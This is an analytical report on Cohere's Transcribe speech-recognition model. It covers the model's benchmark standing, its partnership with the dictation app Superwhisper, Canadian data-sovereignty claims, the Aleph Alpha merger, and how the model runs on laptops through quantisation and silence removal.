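### How firm was the first place?

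A model with the lowest average error rate need not be better in any sense that a user would notice. Oh (2026), in *Position*, proposes three simple tests for such claims, all of which use only the published scores. To apply them to Transcribe and a rival, let δ be the rival's error rate minus Transcribe's on one test set, so that a positive δ is a win for Transcribe. Then:

effect size = mean of δ / standard deviation of δ

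win rate = number of sets with δ > 0 / number of sets

breakdown point = fewest sets whose removal erases the lead / number of sets

The effect size compares the average lead with how much the lead varies from set to set. Oh calls a lead fragile if its effect size or breakdown point is 0.2 or less, or if its win rate is 0.6 or less. He bases these thresholds partly on statistical conventions and deliberately keeps them lenient.

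Against Zoom Scribe v1, the eight values of δ, in the order of the table of test sets, are 1.88, −1.31, 0.28, 0.38, 0.44, −1.49, 0.73 and −0.50. They add up to 0.41, so the mean is 0.05. The standard deviation is about 1.1, which makes the effect size about 0.05, far below the threshold. Transcribe wins five of eight sets, a rate of 0.63, and narrowly passes the test of consistency. (If each set were a coin toss, a model would still win five or more about 36% of the time.)

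Removing just one of the eight datasets can put Zoom's model ahead of Transcribe, so the breakdown point is one in eight, or 0.13. Removing AMI takes 1.88 off Transcribe's total lead of 0.41, which leaves Zoom ahead by 1.47. Removing only TED-LIUM or only the noisier LibriSpeech set also puts Zoom ahead. Transcribe therefore fails two of the three tests against Zoom. The two models were about equally accurate on average but had different strengths, and a bank would have had good reason to prefer Zoom's.

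Against Whisper Large v3, Transcribe passes all three. Its mean lead is 2.02 points, with an effect size of about 0.8, conventionally considered large. Transcribe wins seven of the eight sets and loses SPGISpeech by 0.14 points. Reversing the result would require removing all seven. Almost half of the total lead comes from AMI, though, so the difference is much smaller for a user who never records meetings.

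Close results like the one against Zoom are common. Oh applied the tests to ten public rankings in fields from language models to time-series forecasting, and in more than half of the comparisons among leading models, the winner failed at least one test. In the ranking he examined most closely, failures were most frequent among the top ten models, where developers are most likely to claim a record. Oh's data end on 31 December 2025, so they exclude Transcribe. For speech, it also matters that the tests cannot detect when a developer has fitted a model to the test sets, because such a model may win consistently and by a wide margin.

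### What human listeners preferred

Cohere also had trained annotators compare two models' transcripts of the same real-world audio and choose the better one. Cohere told them to give most weight to whether a transcript preserved the meaning. They also considered invented text, the spelling of names, and whether the transcript was verbatim and suitably formatted. These criteria are closer than word error rate to what a dictation user cares about.

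Cohere published the results as charts. According to a July roundup of speech models that gmagazine republished from the technology site MarkTechPost, annotators preferred Transcribe in 61% of comparisons on average, with 64% against Whisper Large v3 and 78% against Granite Speech 4.0. Both figures are above the average, so Transcribe must have scored below 61% against at least one other model.

The post concludes that automated metrics and human judgements were consistent. Both favoured Transcribe over these rivals, but by different margins. On the leaderboard, Granite Speech was only 0.10 points behind Transcribe and Whisper was two points behind. When annotators compared the models, Granite Speech lost heavily to Transcribe and Whisper did much better. Punctuation, one of Whisper's strengths, may explain part of this, because the annotators could see it and the leaderboard doesn't score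 it.

The post doesn't give the number of annotators or recordings, or explain how Cohere chose the audio or counted ties. Chance alone could move a 64% result by about nine points in either direction with 100 comparisons per rival, but by only two with 2,000. The results are useful evidence that the leaderboard wasn't misleading about Transcribe's quality, but an independent repeat would be stronger evidence because Cohere ran this test itself.

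### The private test sets of May

Anyone can download the leaderboard's eight English test sets, including the reference transcripts, which makes the scores easy to check but also easy to inflate. Appen (2026), which sells speech data and so has a commercial interest in the subject, lists three ways to inflate them: training on the test recordings themselves, collecting training data that closely resembles them, and tuning a model for the average score at the expense of other speech. Hume AI, which develops voice models, found a similar problem. Some models seemed to recognise from the sound of a recording which benchmark it belonged to, so their scores overstated how well they could transcribe speech in general.

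The leaderboard originally had modest protection against companies training on its test sets. Srivastav and colleagues included at least one set in each ranking whose licence forbids commercial use, which gives companies a legal reason not to train on it. Transcribe came third of nine on the English one, TED-LIUM. This counts slightly in its favour, as does Cohere's statement that it searched its training data for overlap.

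In May, Hugging Face added private recordings, which developers cannot download, to the Open ASR Leaderboard. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) describes eleven sets from the suppliers Appen and DataoceanAI, totaling about 30 hours. Six contain scripted speech and five contain conversation. The speakers have American, British, Australian, Indian and Canadian accents. Developers submit their models as before, and Hugging Face runs them on the private recordings.

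Hugging Face shows only combined results, to prevent developers from working out which supplier's data would help them most. It gives figures for scripted speech, conversation, American accents and other accents, and an overall figure that weights the two suppliers equally. One of the sets is an hour and a half of Canadian English, but the public cannot see any model's score on it.

Wei Chu, a researcher at the speech-data company Olewave, commented under the announcement that both suppliers of the private recordings also sell data to developers of speech models. Hugging Face replied that it completely agreed caution was needed. It had asked the suppliers not to sell these recordings, but conceded that similar ones could still give a customer an advantage. Partly for this reason, the leaderboard's main average leaves out the private sets unless a visitor switches them on.

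The announcement contains no scores for individual models. The roundup that gmagazine republished, dated 23 July, reports that Zoom Scribe v1 rose from fourth place to first when the private sets were included. It does not give Transcribe's score or place, but Zoom's first place puts Transcribe behind it on the combined average. Transcribe therefore did not keep the narrow lead that Cohere announced in March once the average included recordings that developers had never seen. It is unclear how far behind Transcribe was, or whether it also lost ground to Parakeet.

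### The far-field leaderboard of June

A second new test was more favourable to Transcribe. On 9 June, Treble Technologies (2026), an Icelandic company that simulates how sound behaves in rooms, and Hugging Face launched a ranking for far-field speech, which is speech recorded from some distance. In a large room, each word reaches the microphone directly and then as echoes from the walls, floor and furniture. The echo of one syllable can cover the start of the next. Treble computes these echoes for virtual rooms, so it can test the same kind of speech at different distances and with different amounts of echo.

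Treble Technologies' *ASR leaderboard* reports separate error rates for several conditions. The easiest is speech close to the microphone. The harder ones include echo that Treble measured in real rooms or simulated, increasing background noise, and speakers who move around. The launch announcement also mentions competing speech, where someone else talks at the same time. Developers submit a model by name, and it runs against a hidden test set on one Nvidia L4, a smaller data-centre processor than the A100.

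Transcribe was in first place on the leaderboard by late July, according to Superwhisper's announcement, *Superwhisper partners with Cohere to bring Transcribe to local dictation* (James, 2026). James gives no score or margin, and writes that the leaderboard had launched "this month", though it had opened seven weeks earlier. First place on a new leaderboard also depends on who has entered so far. Cohere, Nvidia and IBM were among the companies that had shown interest at the launch.

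Even so, the result is good evidence that Transcribe is accurate in difficult rooms. Cohere released the model almost eleven weeks before the leaderboard opened, so it could not have tuned it to this test. The result also agrees with Transcribe's score on AMI, where its lead over Zoom was largest. Cohere's engineers mixed background noise into the training recordings, which may have helped.

The benefit for dictation depends on the microphone. Headset users gain little from a model that copes with echo, but people who dictate to a laptop in a tiled kitchen, or beside a colleague on the phone, may gain much more than the English averages suggest.

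### Where Transcribe stood in July

IBM's Granite Speech 4.1 2B passed Transcribe on the main leaderboard about five weeks after Transcribe's release. Granite came out on 29 April, and IBM (2026) reports an average of 5.33% and a speed factor of 231. Codesota's *Speech-to-text*, a copy of the ranking from 22 May, lists Granite first with the same 5.33%, followed by Transcribe and Smallest AI's cloud service Pulse Pro, tied at 5.42%.

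Granite's lead of 0.09 points was no more decisive than Transcribe's earlier lead over Zoom. IBM lists scores for six of the eight test sets, and Transcribe is better on four of them. Granite's advantage comes almost entirely from earnings calls, where its error rate is 8.37% and Transcribe's is 10.84%. Without that set, Transcribe would have stayed ahead. Transcribe is also more than twice as fast as Granite.

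Two newer models had larger leads by July, but their averages are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because they cover seven test sets instead of eight. Audio8's *ARK-ASR-3B* gives an average of 5.04% for a model with a decoder of about 3 billion parameters, and OpenMOSS's *MOSS Transcribe preview 2B* gives 4.87% for one with 2.4 billion parameters in total. OpenMOSS says the leaderboard was no longer running TED-LIUM, the set meant to discourage companies from training on the tests.

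TED talks are among the easier recordings, so leaving them out raises a model's average. The roundup republished in gmagazine recalculated the averages of Transcribe and Granite Speech 4.1 for the remaining seven sets. The same calculation for Zoom, from the scores on Cohere's model card, gives 5.80%:

| Model | Eight sets | Seven sets, without TED-LIUM |
|---|---|---|
| MOSS Transcribe preview 2B | – | 4.87% |
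| ARK-ASR-3B | – | 5.04% |
| Granite Speech 4.1 2B | 5.33% | 5.65% |
| Zoom Scribe v1 | 5.47% | 5.80% |
| Transcribe | 5.42% | 5.84% |

On this basis Transcribe was fifth of the five. Zoom overtook it only because the leaderboard dropped one of the three sets on which Transcribe's lead depended; neither model had changed. The roundup also ranked Zoom fourth before the private sets were switched on.

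ARK beats Transcribe on six of the seven sets and MOSS on five, and both leads pass Oh's three tests. There are two reasons to be careful with them. First, according to the roundup, OpenMOSS disclosed that it had fine-tuned its model on the training portions of the leaderboard's datasets. This is legitimate, but such a model is likely to do better on the leaderboard than on other speech. Second, both models have error rates of about 7% on GigaSpeech, where the best of Cohere's nine models in March had 8.74%. They may be better at podcasts, or the leaderboard may have corrected some of the reference transcripts before scoring the two models.

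A change of that kind would also help explain why Superwhisper's announcement, by James, gives Transcribe's average as 5.35% rather than 5.42%. James does not explain the difference. The model had not changed, and the 1.25% he quotes for "clean audio" is the same LibriSpeech score as in March. Removing TED-LIUM cannot be the reason either, because that raises the average to 5.84%.

The most likely cause is a correction of the test sets. Hume AI notes that the VoxPopuli transcripts contain many errors, and that the research company Artificial Analysis had published a cleaned version. When a reference transcript is wrong, a model that transcribes the speech correctly is charged with an error. Later results from Orze, a system that combines three speech models, refer to cleaned versions of AMI, Earnings22, GigaSpeech and VoxPopuli in the leaderboard's official evaluation, and TED-LIUM is absent.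 LibriSpeech is still the original version there, which fits the unchanged 1.25%. If the leaderboard had introduced some of these corrections by late July, Transcribe's average could easily have fallen from 5.84% to 5.35%. Neither James nor Hugging Face's May announcement confirms this.

James's 5.35% and IBM's 5.33% probably come from different versions of the test, so they don't establish that the two models were practically tied. In July, James's description of Transcribe as "one of the top-ranked models" was fair, but Cohere's claim to first place was out of date. Both descriptions apply to the uncompressed model running on a data-centre processor. Superwhisper later tested the app's compressed version on its own benchmark and measured an error rate of 8.4%.

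## July 2026: the partnership and the all-Canadian claim

Superwhisper announced its partnership with Cohere on Tuesday, 28 July 2026, in a blog post by James. The technology news site BetaKit reported on it the next day, when Superwhisper also released the Mac version with Transcribe. BetaKit interviewed Superwhisper's Nico DiPlacido and quoted nobody from Cohere. The only statement from Cohere in James's post is the message that introduced the model in March, so nearly everything the public knows about the deal comes from Superwhisper. Neither the post nor the article mentions payment, exclusivity or how long the arrangement lasts.

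### What Superwhisper promised

Superwhisper immediately added Transcribe to the top of the app's model library. Users with a Pro plan could download the 1.3-gigabyte model and select it for dictation.

BetaKit also reported plans for Transcribe to "eventually" replace Nvidia's Parakeet as the app's baseline on-device model, and for Superwhisper to connect to Cohere's workplace deployments so that a dictated email could draw on the user's work data. If a sales manager says "tell Anjali we can renew at last year's price", a speech model can only transcribe the words, but a language model with access to the company's contracts could look up the price and put it in the email. BetaKit does not name the Cohere product, but it is probably North, Cohere's platform for AI agents.

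By 27 November Superwhisper had listed no connection to Cohere's software in its changelog. In the same four months it did build links to other companies' products, adding plugins for coding agents, support for Google Calendar and a way to chat with an AI agent about a meeting. Some business customers may have a private connection, since their custom setups would not appear in release notes.

DiPlacido also told BetaKit about a larger meeting feature that would compete with Granola and Fellow.ai but run locally. Since 15 October, the Mac app has had this feature, which records, transcribes and summarises meetings with either cloud or local models.

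### Whether Transcribe replaced Parakeet

James gave a different impression from BetaKit about the default model. According to the blog post, Parakeet "stays the default download only because it covers more languages", and anyone who speaks one of Transcribe's 14 languages should choose Transcribe instead. The two accounts are compatible, since BetaKit described a plan and James described the app on launch day. But BetaKit's readers would expect the default to change, and James did not mention a change. The reason James gave for keeping Parakeet was also unlikely to go away, since the March model would not gain new languages such as Swedish.

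The reason is also less convincing than it looks, because Transcribe's 14 languages include Mandarin and Arabic and so cover more people than the 24 Superwhisper counts for Parakeet. (Superwhisper's own model page, *Under the hood*, confuses the matter by crediting Transcribe with more than 100 languages.) Parakeet has other advantages as a default that James left out. In the app it is a 494-megabyte download, compared with 1.3 gigabytes for Transcribe. Unlike Transcribe, it can show text while the user is still speaking, and it runs on Windows laptops with ARM processors. A default has to work for people who have never opened the model library, and many of them would rather not start with a large download.

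Superwhisper has since moved towards Transcribe without clearly making it the default. On 19 August DiPlacido (2026), in *Introducing the S1 family of models*, recommended Transcribe for offline dictation under the heading "The new defaults for dictation". The next day Superwhisper listed "updated default modes and models" in its changelog without naming them. The company had also begun to suggest a local mode automatically to people with English keyboards, but did not name the speech model. For these users, Parakeet's extra languages are no reason to choose it.

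Superwhisper's documentation page *Choose a model and create your first mode*, from late November, describes Transcribe as "our first pick for on-device", but users who want a local setup have to select it themselves. Superwhisper's list of voice models from early December suggests either Transcribe or Parakeet for local use. So Transcribe had become the recommended on-device model for most purposes, but Superwhisper had not announced that Transcribe had replaced Parakeet as the default.

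By then the question mattered less than in July, because Superwhisper was steering most new users to the cloud. It had formally launched S1-Voice, its own cloud speech model, three weeks after announcing the partnership. Since 20 October, new modes have used S1-Voice wherever the user or employer allows cloud models. The documentation labels the cloud setup "start here" and recommends it for "most users". Transcribe could therefore become the baseline local model, as BetaKit reported, without being the model a typical new customer uses.

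### What a partnership adds to a free model

Superwhisper did not need a partnership to offer Transcribe, because the model's Apache 2.0 licence already allowed it. Other developers had added the model much sooner. FluidVoice, a dictation app, did so in late March and described itself as the first transcription app to offer it. hyprwhspr, another dictation program, followed within days and marked the addition with a Canadian flag. VoiceInk's *Local Models* and OpenWhispr's documentation also list Cohere's model.

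On 8 April a Superwhisper user posted a request, *Local transcription using cohere-transcribe-03-2026*, on the company's feedback site. The user relied on Parakeet and hoped for better accuracy and higher throughput, especially on long recordings. It was reasonable to expect better accuracy but not higher throughput, since Parakeet was more than six times as fast on the leaderboard. Superwhisper released the model sixteen weeks after the request.

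Superwhisper used some of that time to fit Transcribe into the app. James describes a "vocabulary wrapper", software that applies the user's custom vocabulary to the model. Superwhisper also added automatic language detection a week after the launch. Neither feature required Cohere's cooperation.

The licence does not allow use of Cohere's name except to say where the model came from. A partner can use both names in a headline, and for a company of about four people selling to businesses, that may be more useful than technical help. DiPlacido told BetaKit that the partnership was a way to get the product in front of more people at large organisations. Cohere already sells to such organisations. The other benefit that a licence cannot provide is the connection to users' work data, because it involves Cohere's commercial software. Superwhisper had not announced that connection by late November.

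Cohere's motive is less obvious, since Superwhisper's customers don't pay it when they run Transcribe on a laptop. Cohere offers the model free through a rate-limited service for experiments. For heavier use, it sells Model Vault, a private cloud service priced by the hour. A person dictating emails on a MacBook needs neither service, and Cohere doesn't receive that person's recordings, which would have been useful for improving the model.

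The partnership gets many people using one of Cohere's models every day. Cohere has no consumer app, and few office workers had any reason to know its name. Some of the people who dictate with Transcribe work for companies that might buy North or Model Vault. The product also fits Cohere's pitch to businesses, which is AI that runs where the customer wants and keeps data under the customer's control. Cohere has not published its reasons for the partnership, so these motives are inferred. The partnership probably cost Cohere little, because it had already built and released the model.

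### A small company in an expensive market

By the time of the partnership, business plans had grown to 40 percent of Superwhisper's revenue. While an individual may pick a dictation app because it feels quick, a bank or a hospital first wants to know where the recordings go. Superwhisper can give a simple answer if the recordings stay on the employee's computer.

Wispr Flow, a competitor and the market leader, also completed the funding round it had been negotiating. The round closed on 17 August at a valuation of US$2 billion, up from $700 million the previous November. *Wispr Series B hits $2bn as Menlo bets the text box dies* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company raised $280 million, bringing its total funding to $361 million.

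Matt Kraning, a partner at Menlo Ventures, which led the round, argued that AI models had become capable enough but ordinary people still lacked a good way to tell them what they wanted. He justified the price on that basis rather than by the size of the dictation market. "Dictation is how you get in the door," he told *Fortune*. Investors have an incentive to describe a company's market as larger than it looks, but Superwhisper's plan to connect dictation to a company's work data rests on much the same idea.

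Wispr used the occasion to preview Canto, its first in-house speech recognition model. Superwhisper had no outside investors and could not match that spending. It had trained S1-Voice for the cloud, but for on-device use it could use a 2-billion-parameter model that Cohere had paid to develop and put its own effort into the app. This makes sense for a small firm, though it gives Superwhisper no advantage over VoiceInk or FluidVoice, which can use the same model.

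The Canadian claim was a way to stand out that those apps could not simply download.

### How much of the stack is Canadian

James wrote that customers "can now run a fully Canadian, sovereign stack end to end". A stack is the set of technologies that a product depends on, each built on the one below. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which the Canadian government published in June, lists the layers as energy, chips, compute (the machines that do the processing), models and applications.

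The all-Canadian claim is strongest for the app and the model. Superwhisper develops the app in Toronto and has no outside shareholders. Cohere trained all of Transcribe's parameters itself. The model's design comes largely from researchers at Google and Nvidia, but they published their work for anyone to use, and hardly any modern speech model would count as one country's product if foreign ideas disqualified it.

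The government worries that Canadian organisations rent their computing from foreign providers. Unlike most AI products, dictation with Transcribe in Superwhisper runs on the customer's own laptop or phone, so it requires no rented computing. A customer in Halifax therefore keeps the computing in Canada, as BetaKit's more modest wording suggests. It says the product "can be run locally", so the data need not go to a foreign-owned cloud.

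Below that, almost nothing is Canadian. On a Mac, Apple designed the processor and wrote the operating system, and Superwhisper runs Transcribe through MLX, Apple's software library for machine learning. On a Windows PC, Microsoft wrote the operating system, and the graphics processor usually comes from Nvidia, AMD or Intel. The government concedes in its strategy that the manufacture of AI chips "sits almost entirely offshore". No dictation product could be all-Canadian if the chips counted, so Superwhisper is no worse than its competitors here, but "end to end" is still a poor description of a product that runs on American processors and operating systems.

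Many customers will also use foreign software after transcription, when a language model tidies up the text. Superwhisper's cloud options include models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The on-device models it lists come from OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft in the United States, Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China. None comes from Cohere. Superwhisper had its own small on-device language model, S1-mini, but it was still experimental when James wrote the post. For the first three weeks, a customer who wanted everything to be Canadian and on-device therefore had to use an experimental feature or do without the tidying.

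S1-mini left its experimental stage on 19 August, which made the claim more accurate than it had been in July. DiPlacido says in the post that Superwhisper trained and fine-tuned the S1 models in-house, but does not say whether S1-mini started from another company's open-weight model, as small language models often do.

The finished text usually leaves the computer anyway. If the customer dictates into Gmail or Slack, the words end up on an American company's servers even though the speech model is Canadian. The audio stays on the computer, and it can contain things the message doesn't, such as a colleague talking in the background or a sentence the speaker took back. Keeping the audio local is a modest gain for an email and a larger one for a doctor whose notes go into a records system that the hospital runs itself.

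### The CLOUD Act

The legal worry about foreign clouds is mostly about American law. In 2013 US prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for emails it kept on a server in Dublin. Microsoft refused, arguing that an American warrant did not cover data in Ireland. The case had reached the Supreme Court when Congress settled the question in March 2018 with the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act.

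Under the Act, a provider subject to US jurisdiction must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control" when it receives a valid order, even if it stores the data in another country. For the content of messages, investigators normally need a warrant from an American judge, but a Canadian court may have no role. The Act therefore still applies to data on a server in Montreal if an American company controls the server.

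The law applies to companies that offer communications, storage or processing to the public, and cloud transcription probably counts. Suppose a lawyer in Ottawa dictates notes about a client. If an American cloud service transcribes the notes and keeps the recording, a US court can order the service to produce it. If the service deletes the recording immediately, there is much less to produce, but the lawyer has to trust that it does. If the model runs on the lawyer's laptop, no service ever has the recording, and American investigators would have to get access to the laptop, normally by asking the Canadian authorities for help.

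This advantage is the best argument for the product, but it does not depend on the model being Canadian. Parakeet is an American model, but Nvidia receives no audio when somebody runs it on a laptop in Ottawa, so it has none for a court to demand either. Superwhisper's customers already had this protection with Parakeet in 2025 and with OpenAI's Whisper before that. Transcribe gave them a more accurate model with the same protection.

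A Canadian company's cloud would not necessarily have kept the audio out of reach of US authorities. In a release that Mila published in May, Cohere described itself as "Headquartered in Toronto and San Francisco", with another office in New York. A company with that much business in the United States could well face a US order for data on its Canadian servers. Superwhisper's customers avoid this risk because Transcribe doesn't send Cohere anything.

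The Canadian government is also concerned that a foreign government could order a company to cut Canadians off. It wants Canada's AI infrastructure to avoid platforms that can be "restricted or withdrawn" in this way. As an open-weight model, Transcribe does well by this standard. Once downloaded, it works offline, and its Apache licence does not expire. Here too, Parakeet's published weights offer much the same security. Customers depend more on the operating system than on either model.

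The model's nationality matters more for industrial policy than for protecting recordings. The government wants to support "globally competitive Canadian champions" and names Cohere among the companies in the country's model layer. Choosing Transcribe over Parakeet helps a Canadian company become better known, which may be a good enough reason for a Canadian ministry or bank to choose it.

### Cohere's owners and the merger with Aleph Alpha

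Cohere's ownership is much more international than Superwhisper's. By May, Cohere had raised about US$1.6 billion. Its Canadian investors include the federally owned Business Development Bank of Canada and the pension funds PSP Investments and HOOPP. Its American investors include AMD, Salesforce, Oracle, Cisco and Nvidia, whose Parakeet model Transcribe was supposed to replace in Superwhisper.

In April, Cohere had also announced plans to merge with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company from Heidelberg. The two signed a final agreement on 16 September, seven weeks after James's post. The combined company will keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin, as Soltys (2026) reported in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*. Cohere expects it to have more than 1,000 employees and will keep the Heidelberg office as a research centre. Ilhan Scheer, one of Aleph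 Alpha's two chief executives, is to become chief operating officer. At the time of signing, the deal still needed final approval from regulators.

Cohere is clearly the larger partner. CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, gives Cohere's annual recurring revenue as $240 million, whereas Aleph Alpha took in less than €1 million in 2023. Aleph Alpha had also stopped competing to build the most advanced models and turned to software for integrating AI into organisations. Cohere will therefore probably continue to do most of the combined company's work on models.

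The more important German participant may be the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl. CFi.CN reports that the group will invest €500 million and supply computing power through its cloud business, StackIT. The April plan valued the combined company at about $20 billion. At that price, €500 million (about $573 million) would buy roughly 3 percent in ordinary shares, but the group's actual stake is not public. In late October a German financial news service reworded its headline to say only that the group was investing heavily, and explained in *KORREKTUR* (2026) that nobody had disclosed the investors' exact shares.

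ServerNews' *Cohere и Aleph Alpha договорились о слиянии* (2026) mentions a report that a consortium backed by the Canadian government might put another $3 billion into Cohere, more than five times the Schwarz Group's sum. Cohere (2026) promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty" in its press release.

The merger makes "fully Canadian" harder to defend, but it weakens "sovereign" less, at least as the Canadian government uses the word. The national strategy follows what it calls a "build-partner-buy" approach, in which Canada builds important technology at home where it can and otherwise works with trusted allies or buys what is on the market. Germany is such an ally. The two governments have launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance to share AI infrastructure and standards, according to VIATEC, a technology association in Victoria. Superwhisper's customers can also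 keep using the Transcribe model released in March, whoever owns Cohere in future.

### The 60 percent target

James also connected the partnership to national policy. According to the post, sovereign tools are important for raising the share of Canadian businesses that use AI from 12 to 60 percent by 2034. The figures are correct. The Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) records that Prime Minister Mark Carney announced the strategy on 4 June, and lists this goal among the intended outcomes.

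The 12 percent figure, from Statistics Canada, was already a year old. It is the share of businesses that used AI to produce goods or services between mid-2024 and mid-2025. About 14.5 percent planned to do so by mid-2026. Going from 12 to 60 percent in the eight years after the strategy's publication would take an average rise of six percentage points a year, more than twice the increase businesses were planning.

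The government's definition of adoption is unclear. The baseline concerns the use of AI in producing goods or services, but elsewhere the government describes the goal as 60 percent of businesses having "adopted AI tools", which sounds much easier to meet. The strategy also gives an adoption rate of about 8 percent for small and medium-sized businesses, and counts 99 percent of Canadian businesses as micro, small or medium-sized. Even if every large business used AI, a rate of 8 percent among the rest would make the national figure only about 9 percent. The 8 and 12 percent figures must therefore come from different definitions or samples. Whether a plumbing firm counts as an adopter because its owner dictates invoices with Superwhisper might depend on the definition used.

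The Canadian Science Policy Centre's editorial *We Should Not Care So Much About AI Adoption Rates* (2026) calls the AI adoption goal "a target made for the headlines" and objects to the implication that productivity and jobs will follow once enough businesses use AI. For example, giving one employee in each firm a dictation app would easily raise the adoption rate but barely change the country's output.

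The government's evidence only partly supports James's argument. The government treats trust as a condition for adoption and hopes that Canadians will trust systems built and governed at home. But 78 percent of the businesses that don't use AI told Statistics Canada that they could not see how it would benefit what they sell, which has little to do with where a model was made. The Superwhisper app itself is a better answer for these businesses, because someone who types slowly can see the use of dictation within a minute, with either Transcribe or Parakeet.

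## How Transcribe runs on a user's device

To use Transcribe, a Superwhisper customer with a Pro plan downloads a 1.3 GB file from the app's model library. Cohere's published weights take up about 4 GB. Superwhisper shrank them through quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits.

### Two billion parameters in 1.3 GB

Two billion parameters take up 4 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) each, or 1 GB at 4 bits (half a byte) each.

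Four bits can represent only 16 different values, which is far too few if the same 16 have to serve the whole model. Quantisation software therefore divides the parameters into small groups and gives each group its own scale. MLX, the Apple library that runs Transcribe on a Mac, uses groups of 64 by default and approximates each parameter w as

w ≈ s × q + b

where q is a whole number from 0 to 15, b is the smallest value in the group and s is the step from one level to the next. If the values in a group range from −0.30 to 0.45, the step is 0.75 / 15, or 0.05. The nearest level to a parameter of 0.12 is 8, which the software reads back as 0.10.

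The file also stores s and b for every group. At 16 bits each, they bring the group's total to 64 × 4 + 32 = 288 bits, or 4.5 bits per parameter. The 16-bit file in OpenASR's *Cohere Transcribe 03-2026*, a conversion of the model for another program, is 4.14 GB, which implies 2.07 billion parameters. At 4.5 bits each, those parameters would take up 1.16 GB. The remaining 0.14 GB of Superwhisper's download is probably from layers that the company left at 16 bits, as developers often do where rounding would harm accuracy most or save little space. About 100 million parameters, a twentieth of the model, would account for it. OpenASR's own 4-bit file is 1.51 GB, so developers clearly differ in how they compress the model.

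Quantisation mainly reduces memory use. In OpenASR's tests, peak memory fell from 5.12 GB at 16 bits to 2.49 GB at 4 bits, a large difference on a laptop with 8 GB. Speed hardly changed. On the graphics processor of an Apple M1, an 11-second clip took about 1.2 seconds to transcribe at 16 bits and 1.1 at 4 bits. The transcripts were identical, but one short clip is weak evidence that quantisation doesn't reduce accuracy. Superwhisper (2026) acknowledges that it "costs a little accuracy", and gives results only for the 4-bit version.

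The user can set how long the app keeps the model in memory after a dictation. A longer period makes the next dictation start faster but leaves less memory for other programs.

### Macs, Windows PCs and iPhones

A developer using MLX describes a model as a series of operations on arrays of numbers, mostly matrix multiplications, and the library runs them on the graphics processor. In a PC with a separate graphics card, the software has to copy the parameters into the card's memory. On an Apple chip, the main processor and the graphics processor share one memory, so MLX can skip the copying. It can also multiply with 4-bit parameters directly, unpacking a few at a time, so the 4 GB version never has to fit in memory.

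Intel Macs cannot run Transcribe in the app. Superwhisper has hidden its MLX voice models on those machines since 29 July, according to its changelog.

Transcribe also runs in the Windows app, where it uses Vulkan, a programming interface that works with graphics processors from several manufacturers. Superwhisper mentions MLX in describing both versions, but Apple built MLX for its own hardware, so the Windows app probably relies on different software. If a PC's graphics processor does not support Vulkan, the app uses the ordinary processor instead, which Superwhisper calls "much slower". As a rough guide, in OpenASR's test on the M1, the ordinary processor took about 2.8 seconds for the clip that took the graphics processor 1.1. Windows laptops with ARM processors cannot run Transcribe.

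Superwhisper has not clearly confirmed that Transcribe runs on the iPhone, although its iPhone app certainly runs some models on the device. BetaKit reported that the all-Canadian product could run on a phone, and Superwhisper's overview of its models lists Transcribe among those that run on a "Mac, PC, or iPhone". But the overview gives the wrong number of languages for Transcribe, so it is not a reliable guide to individual models. Superwhisper's more detailed documentation lists only Apple silicon Macs and Windows for Transcribe, although it does mention an iPhone version of a Japanese Parakeet model. Memory would be an obstacle, since a peak of 2.5 GB is a lot for a phone app.

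### Silence and invented words

After the user finishes speaking, the app evens out the recording's loudness and removes the silent parts. Removing silence matters because Transcribe tends to produce text even when nobody is speaking.

The best-known examples come from Whisper. *The Sound of Silence* (Healy, 2025) quotes a developer who complained that Whisper always transcribed complete silence in Arabic as "Translation by Nancy Qunqar". In German, it credited the subtitles to the broadcaster ZDF. Whisper probably learned these phrases from subtitle files, in which credits often appear when nobody is talking. Superwhisper's customers had similar trouble before the app added Transcribe. In *Hallucination Added to End of Output*, a thread on the company's feedback site, one user wrote that the app "very regularly" put "You" or "thank you" at the end of dictations. An added "thank you" is harder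 to spot in an email than gibberish, because many emails end that way.

A voice activity detector reduces the problem. The page *speech activity detection with Silero VAD* in the manual of Praat, a phonetics program, describes how one widely used detector works. The detector divides the sound into frames of 512 samples, or 32 milliseconds at 16 kHz, and computes the probability that each contains speech. Praat then turns these probabilities into a list of speech segments with start and end times. A ten-second dictation has about 312 frames. If the speaker stops for four of those seconds to think, roughly 125 frames should get a low probability, even if a fan is running. The app can delete those frames before Transcribe processes the rest.

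The developer has to choose the speech probability below which audio is dropped. A strict threshold may cut off whispered words and soft endings, while a lenient one lets fan noise through. This kind of detector responds to any voice, so it will not remove the speech of a colleague talking nearby.

Superwhisper does not describe its own detector in detail, but its release notes for 20 October mention a crash in "voice detection", which suggests that the app does more than measure loudness. The risk of invented text was highest in Transcribe's first weeks in the app. On 6 August, eight days after the Mac release, Superwhisper began to skip short silent clips, and on 3 September it turned silence removal on by default. Until then, users had to turn it on themselves. Superwhisper says only that silence removal "can reduce" invented text. It recommends comparing the raw transcript with the final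 text in the app's history, because the invented words may also have come from the language model.

### Choosing a language

At launch, users had to set Transcribe's language in the app. Superwhisper added automatic detection a week later and has announced improvements to it twice since. A bilingual user can now dictate one email in French and the next in English without changing a setting.

A sentence that mixes French and English is still a problem. If someone in Montreal says "Peux-tu envoyer the signed contract avant vendredi", the app has to pick one language, which will be wrong for part of the sentence. Superwhisper recommends Parakeet's multilingual version for multilingual dictation. Foreign words in a user's custom vocabulary can also cause automatic detection to choose the wrong language, for example when an English speaker's list consists mostly of French colleagues' names.

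### Adding custom vocabulary

Transcribe has no built-in way to accept a list of names. An app developer can add one by influencing the decoder as it generates text or by correcting the text afterwards.

To influence the decoder, the software raises the score of any token that would begin or continue a word on the list:

score = log P(token) + λ

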